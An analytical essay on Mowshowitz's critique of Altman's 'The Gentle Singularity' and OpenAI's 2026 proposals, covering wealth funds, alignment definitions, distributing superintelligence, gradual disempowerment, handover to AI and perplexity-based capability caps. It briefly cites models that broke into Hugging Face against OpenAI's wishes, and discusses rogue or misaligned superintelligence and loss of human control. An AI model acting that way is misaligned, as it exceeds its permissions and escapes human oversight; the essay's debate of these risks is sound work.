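Altman writes that people probably won't adopt a new social contract all at once, but that gradual changes will add up to something big over a few decades. He doesn't name any of these changes. According to Mowshowitz, the journalist Matt Yglesias wished that Altman and others would say which policies they had in mind.

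Mowshowitz gives two reasons why an honest Altman might keep quiet. The first, which he considers strong, is that serious policies for such a future would mean giving up things some people hold sacred, and anyone who names the trade-off before it is clearly unavoidable will be attacked. The second is that a richer world, if people are still alive and in control, can work out its policies later with superintelligent help.

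Yet Altman had named a policy in his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything". He proposed taxing companies above a certain size at 2.5 percent of their market value each year, payable in shares to a public fund, as Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* recalls. If the fund kept all its shares, it would own roughly 22 percent of each company after ten years. GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*, a webinar about the proposal, introduces the essay as a response to AI pushing the price of many kinds of labour towards zero. That premise is much closer to Mowshowitz's view of the job market than anything in "The Gentle Singularity". The 2021 proposal also makes fear of attack a less convincing excuse, since Altman had already taken that risk.

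OpenAI gave Yglesias a fuller answer in April 2026, ten months after the essay. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* include a public wealth fund, a shift of taxation towards capital, and safety nets that expand automatically when disruption passes a set threshold. OpenAI also wants to expand jobs in care, education and community services, which roughly adds public support to Altman's point about caring for people. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "early and exploratory" but says that incremental changes "won't be enough". Goldman (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'* that critics see the proposals as a cover for "regulatory nihilism", but they are specific enough to debate whatever OpenAI's motives.

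Mowshowitz's deeper objection is that nobody could enforce the social contract. Thomas Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest, and so they need common rules. Rulers have also needed other people to work, pay taxes and fight. With superintelligence, whoever controlled the machines might not need other people for any of this. Mowshowitz thinks a very rich world would choose to treat its less fortunate members rather well, but "nothing will be forcing the elite to do so".

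If he is right, people can't count on settling the policies later, because most of them would have less bargaining power by then. A public fund that already owned a fifth of the largest companies would be harder to take away than a promise to create one, but it would still depend on a government that respects its citizens' property.

For now, voters can still make demands, and they may do so forcefully. Nate Silver, the election forecaster, argued on his website in 2026 that the transition won't be gentle, and expected it to have profound and unpredictable effects on politics. In a later piece there, *Why does everyone hate data centers?*, he described how out of touch Silicon Valley had become with the rest of the country's concerns.

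Altman's precedent supports Silver. He cites job change after the industrial revolution as a good example of people adopting new tools quickly. In the 1810s, English textile workers smashed the new machines, and Parliament made machine-breaking a hanging offence. People took generations to adapt, and many of the workers who lost their trades never found better ones. Altman expects far larger changes by 2035.

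## Is "solve alignment, then share superintelligence widely" a plan?

Altman suggests that the best path forward is "something like" solving alignment, then making superintelligence cheap, widespread and not too concentrated. He defines solving alignment as being able to "robustly guarantee" that AI systems learn and act towards what people collectively want over the long term. Once superintelligence is widespread, users would have a lot of freedom within broad bounds that society sets.

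Mowshowitz sums up whatever comes after that as muddling through. He calls the plan contradictory and thinks it leaves the hard questions unanswered. Most of his objections are questions of a sentence or less, so they need some elaboration before anyone can judge them.

### The social media example

Altman's one example of misaligned AI is the algorithm behind a social media feed. Suppose the algorithm can show a woman either a string of angry clips, which she would watch for half an hour and later regret, or a message from an old friend, which she would read in two minutes and be glad of. If the company trained it to maximise viewing time, it shows her the clips. Altman complains that such algorithms are very good at identifying people's short-term preferences and use them to override the long-term ones.

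Mowshowitz finds Altman's example of a misaligned feed helpful but points out that the feed is aligned with the company that owns it. By "misaligned", Altman has to mean that it fails the user's longer-term interests, and he doesn't say how long the term is or how far an AI should overrule what someone asks for now. Mowshowitz then imagines a feed that serves its user's true preferences. It might be so good that people spend too much time on it, or it might do too little to push them towards making friends. The example also concerns what one person wants, while Altman defines alignment by what people want collectively, so a feed could satisfy its user and still fail his definition.

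Mowshowitz also considers this an easy case, because everyone knows how to make feeds better for users and why companies don't do it. OpenAI soon had the same incentives, because in September 2025 it launched Sora, an app with a feed of short AI-generated videos. Mowshowitz liked the new video generator but disliked the social network built around it. Altman promised to optimise for long-term satisfaction, and to change or close the service if most users, looking back over six months, didn't feel it had made their lives better. That is a sensible test of long-term preference, though it covers only the user's side and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had passed.

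Lifland, one of the AI 2027 forecasters, was glad that Altman had published the essay but worried about this account of alignment. He mainly fears that people won't be able to align a superintelligence to any goal, whereas Altman's example of social media feeds implies that the danger is aligning it only to short-term goals. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety group Palisade Research, thought Altman "wildly optimistic" but defended his definition of alignment. Ladish argued that anyone who can align an AI to a long-term goal can align it to some goal, so the definition already covers Lifland's problem. Lifland replied that the example still gives the wrong impression.

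Ladish is right about the definition and Lifland about the example. The engineers behind a feed choose what it maximises, and if they chose something better for users, it would maximise that. Nobody yet knows how to make a system much smarter than its makers keep pursuing the goal they chose for it. The models that broke into Hugging Face would have been a better example, because OpenAI never wanted them to do that.

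### Solving alignment

Mowshowitz's plainest objection is that Altman offers no method. "How the heck do you propose we do that?" he asks. The question is fair, though a short essay can't be expected to set out a research programme. The more serious gap is that Altman puts alignment before wide release but never says what a company should do if it learns to build superintelligence before it learns to align it, which was a real possibility on his own timeline.

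OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, partly answered this question in September 2026. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki regards alignment as the core problem of AI research, expects recursive self-improvement within a few years and thinks nobody is prepared for the consequences. He says OpenAI will hold back further scaling when it needs to, but that it can't manage the problem alone and that enforcing safety standards will take international coordination. So fifteen months after Altman's essay, alignment was still an unsolved research problem, but OpenAI had at least started to say what it would do in the meantime.

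Mowshowitz then asks how users can have much freedom if every AI is working towards what people collectively want. Suppose every driver in a town asks an AI for the fastest route home, and that route runs past a primary school. An AI that obeys each driver would send them all past the school, while one that serves the town would send some of them by a slower route.

Mowshowitz overstates the problem when he calls this a contradiction. A town can close the road by the school and let people drive wherever else they like, and Altman's "broad bounds" could work the same way. But within those bounds the AI does what its user wants, so only the bounds protect everyone else. They would then have to provide most of the protection that he expects from alignment, and Altman doesn't suggest any bounds.

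Mowshowitz also asks who decides what people collectively want. The question is hard because there may be no consistent collective preference. Suppose a third of the population ranks three policies in the order A, B, C, another third prefers B, C, A, and the rest prefer C, A, B. Then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. An AI could act on the collective will in this case only after someone chose a rule for breaking the cycle, and that choice would determine which policy wins.

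### Sharing it

Alignment also has to survive wide distribution. If a company gives people the model itself, anyone with enough skill and hardware can retrain it to pursue other goals. If the company keeps the model and sells access, it can protect the alignment, but it also keeps the power that Altman wants to spread.

This risk grows with the number of superintelligences. Suppose 10,000 organisations each run their own, and each system has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of breaking its alignment, by accident or on purpose. If those chances are independent, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one does so within a year. Altman could reply that society is resilient and that the other 9,999 systems would contain the rogue one. That may be achievable, but he can't assume it. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a version of this idea in *Being Against Handoverism*. It comes from the computer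 scientist Boaz Barak, who wants aligned AIs to stay far enough ahead to keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. But Barak thinks people will quickly lose control on the current path, and the better path would need a cap on the speed of progress that he doesn't know how to set.

Altman's hope that no single country will hold too much of this power is hard to reconcile with talk that America must win the AI race. Mowshowitz asks how "certain people" would feel about that hope, and why anyone would expect the winner to share voluntarily. Winning is compatible with sharing if sharing means giving others access. The United States, for example, lets the whole world use GPS but controls the satellites, and until 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. A country could share superintelligence in the same way and keep control of it, so the objection holds if Altman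 means to spread control as well as use.

Some readers of the response thought Mowshowitz had missed the most obvious question. One asked what in the plan would stop Altman from gaining control of everyone else. If the head of an AI company can privately instruct a superintelligence, he might use it to shape public opinion in ways nobody has imagined, and an autocracy with that kind of help could be impossible to overthrow. The same reader thought Altman had an obvious reason to play down the danger, because he is one of the few people who might end up with the power.

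Altman lists "person" first among those who shouldn't hold too much superintelligence, but he names no mechanism to prevent it. OpenAI had one in 2023, when its board could dismiss him and did. He was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. The episode suggests that a board's formal authority is a weak check on a chief executive whose staff and investors want him back, though it isn't evidence that he wants to rule anyone. A superintelligence would give such a person far more bargaining power.

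### Losing control without a takeover

Mowshowitz asks how people would avoid "inevitable gradual disempowerment" even if nobody seizes power. He doesn't explain the term, which comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors. The paper argues that people could lose their influence over the future without any AI rebelling.

Their argument extends the point about rulers needing other people to the economy and culture, where employers need workers and ideas spread only if people pass them on. This dependence has kept institutions roughly in line with human interests, even where votes and laws did not. AI can take over each of these roles, and a company or ministry that keeps people in them will fall behind competitors that don't. Losing influence in one area then weakens people's influence in the others. As more wealth flows through AI-run businesses,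 it buys more influence over politics and the media, and people have fewer ways to regain influence by voting, striking or arguing.

Spreading superintelligence widely doesn't stop this, because everyone who has it faces the same pressure to delegate. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon described that pressure in a comment that Mowshowitz collects in *Being Against Handoverism*. Roon wrote that opposing handing things over to AI is easy in principle, but that for decades nothing has predicted an organisation's success better than betting on machines, and that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI whatever their original goal.

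"Inevitable" is still too strong. An AI that acted on what people collectively want over the long term would presumably notice them losing their influence, warn them and help them stop it. If Altman could deliver the alignment he describes, he would have a decent answer. But an AI that only obeys its user has no reason to object when a manager hands it one more decision, since that is what the manager wants. Altman's plan therefore becomes more vulnerable to this objection as it relies more on user freedom.

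### "You first"

Altman writes that the sooner the world starts a conversation about the bounds and about "collective alignment", the better. Mowshowitz replies that Altman had a chance to start it and told everyone else to go first. This criticism is fair, but it is slightly at odds with Mowshowitz's own view that Altman has good reason not to name unpopular trade-offs early. Mowshowitz also thinks society has shown it can't discuss these matters seriously. If so, it might not have helped much for Altman to start the conversation.

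Mowshowitz concedes that these questions were not the point of "The Gentle Singularity", but he raises them because he thinks a singularity can stay gentle, or end well, only if someone answers them correctly. The concession matters more for judging the essay, since Altman presented his two steps only as a sketch, than for judging his forecast, because his "probably" depends on that sketch working.

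### The statement of November 2026

Altman joined the discussion in earnest in September 2026, when he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI. On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI to "maximize human empowerment", and they treat this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

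Altman and Brockman propose two principles, which Downes (2026) quotes in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as their piece. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. Altman and Brockman also say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

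*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports the most important sentence for the argument with Mowshowitz: even if OpenAI builds perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". In 2025 Altman moved straight from solving alignment to sharing the results. By late 2026 he no longer thought that solving alignment would be enough. Mowshowitz's question about gradual disempowerment was based on the same premise.

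OpenAI wants to track progress partly with a number called perplexity, which Pachocki (2026) had proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* eight days earlier. A language model reads a text and, before each word or word fragment, assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If it gave the fragments that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

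A model that gives every correct fragment a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Pachocki argues that most of what AI can do comes from training a good predictor of this kind, and that other techniques mainly put that predictor to use.

But perplexity is a weak basis for a cap. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared the scores of open-weight models, which anyone can run, on a combined index of capability. Among models whose underlying predictors had the same perplexity, scores still rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-model frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, freezing perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

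Perplexity also can't measure how far an AI exceeds people. Language models overtook humans at predicting text years ago, long before they could do most office work. OpenAI intends to use other tests too, and it wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing, which is closer to what matters.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman's statement doesn't propose a first limit, name anyone to check that companies respect it, or set a penalty for those that don't. Faisal adds that it has no timetable and no role for government, whereas Amodei had published detailed proposals for legislation a few hours earlier. Downes concludes that the statement is a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh on a company that had recently accepted some loss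 by pausing its own training, but it is true that the statement wouldn't oblige anyone to accept a limit.

Several of the 2025 objections therefore still apply. There is still no method for aligning a superintelligence. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, so Mowshowitz could repeat his question, "who decides?" They acknowledge the race by asking for shared rules, so that careful companies don't lose out to reckless ones, but they also accept that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. They count on competition to prevent a concentration of power, and it may well stop any one person, including Altman, from controlling superintelligence, but it also gives every company a reason to break the limits.

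### Altman's interview of 6 December

Altman went further on the podcast of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026), he said that "we are on the eve of the singularity", although in July he had thought we were already in it. He called himself a natural-born accelerationist who had come to support a cap with regret. He supported it because his confidence that people could "push the button" on full recursive self-improvement without anything going wrong was "not super-high", according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026).

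Eighteen months after the essay, Altman also said that limits on the speed and extent of self-improvement seemed more important to him than making sure everybody can use new models before OpenAI uses them for automated research. In the essay, he had presented wide access as the main thing left to do after alignment, and self-improvement as a source of wonders.

Altman doesn't think the cap has to last forever, "because I think people will get smarter". If he is counting on the merge for this, the cap can loosen only as fast as people and machines merge, and Mowshowitz doubts that they will merge at all. It is also unclear who would impose the cap. According to Sanders, Altman wants governments to do it, while Stanciuc says he is asking AI companies to agree to it. A government could punish a company that cheated, but a voluntary agreement would last only as long as every company preferred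 it to racing.

### Mowshowitz's reaction

Mowshowitz responded much more warmly to the new position than to the essay. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thanked the company for publishing its figures even though this did it real harm, and called perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. A few days later, *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called Altman and Brockman's statement "excellent". Both posts came out before the podcast.

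He liked the statement because it rejects what he calls handoverism, the idea that people should plan to let AI take charge. Some people in the industry accept that idea. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes someone at a leading AI company who saw rule by a hopefully benevolent AI as humanity's only future after superintelligence. He didn't want this outcome, but he preferred it to everyone dying.

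Mowshowitz argues that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan". He expects strong forces to push people towards a handover once superintelligence exists, and every alternative he knows of looks worse or would soon fail. That would be true even if the AI were aligned, and he sees no reason to think anyone can align it. In *Being Against Handoverism* he concludes that the only better plan he knows is not to build superintelligence. He writes that AI companies know people don't want a handover, but that the companies have nothing better to offer and talk vaguely about doing "something democratic".

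Mowshowitz's own plan, a ban on superintelligence, has some of the same gaps. It would also need a line that developers must not cross, someone to check, and a way to stop a country that refuses to sign. But nobody would have to work out how to control a superintelligence or agree on what goals it should have. Altman and Brockman already accept that never building one would be better than losing control. They want to keep going as long as each set of safeguards seems good enough, whereas Mowshowitz wants to see a credible plan for the endpoint before anyone goes further.
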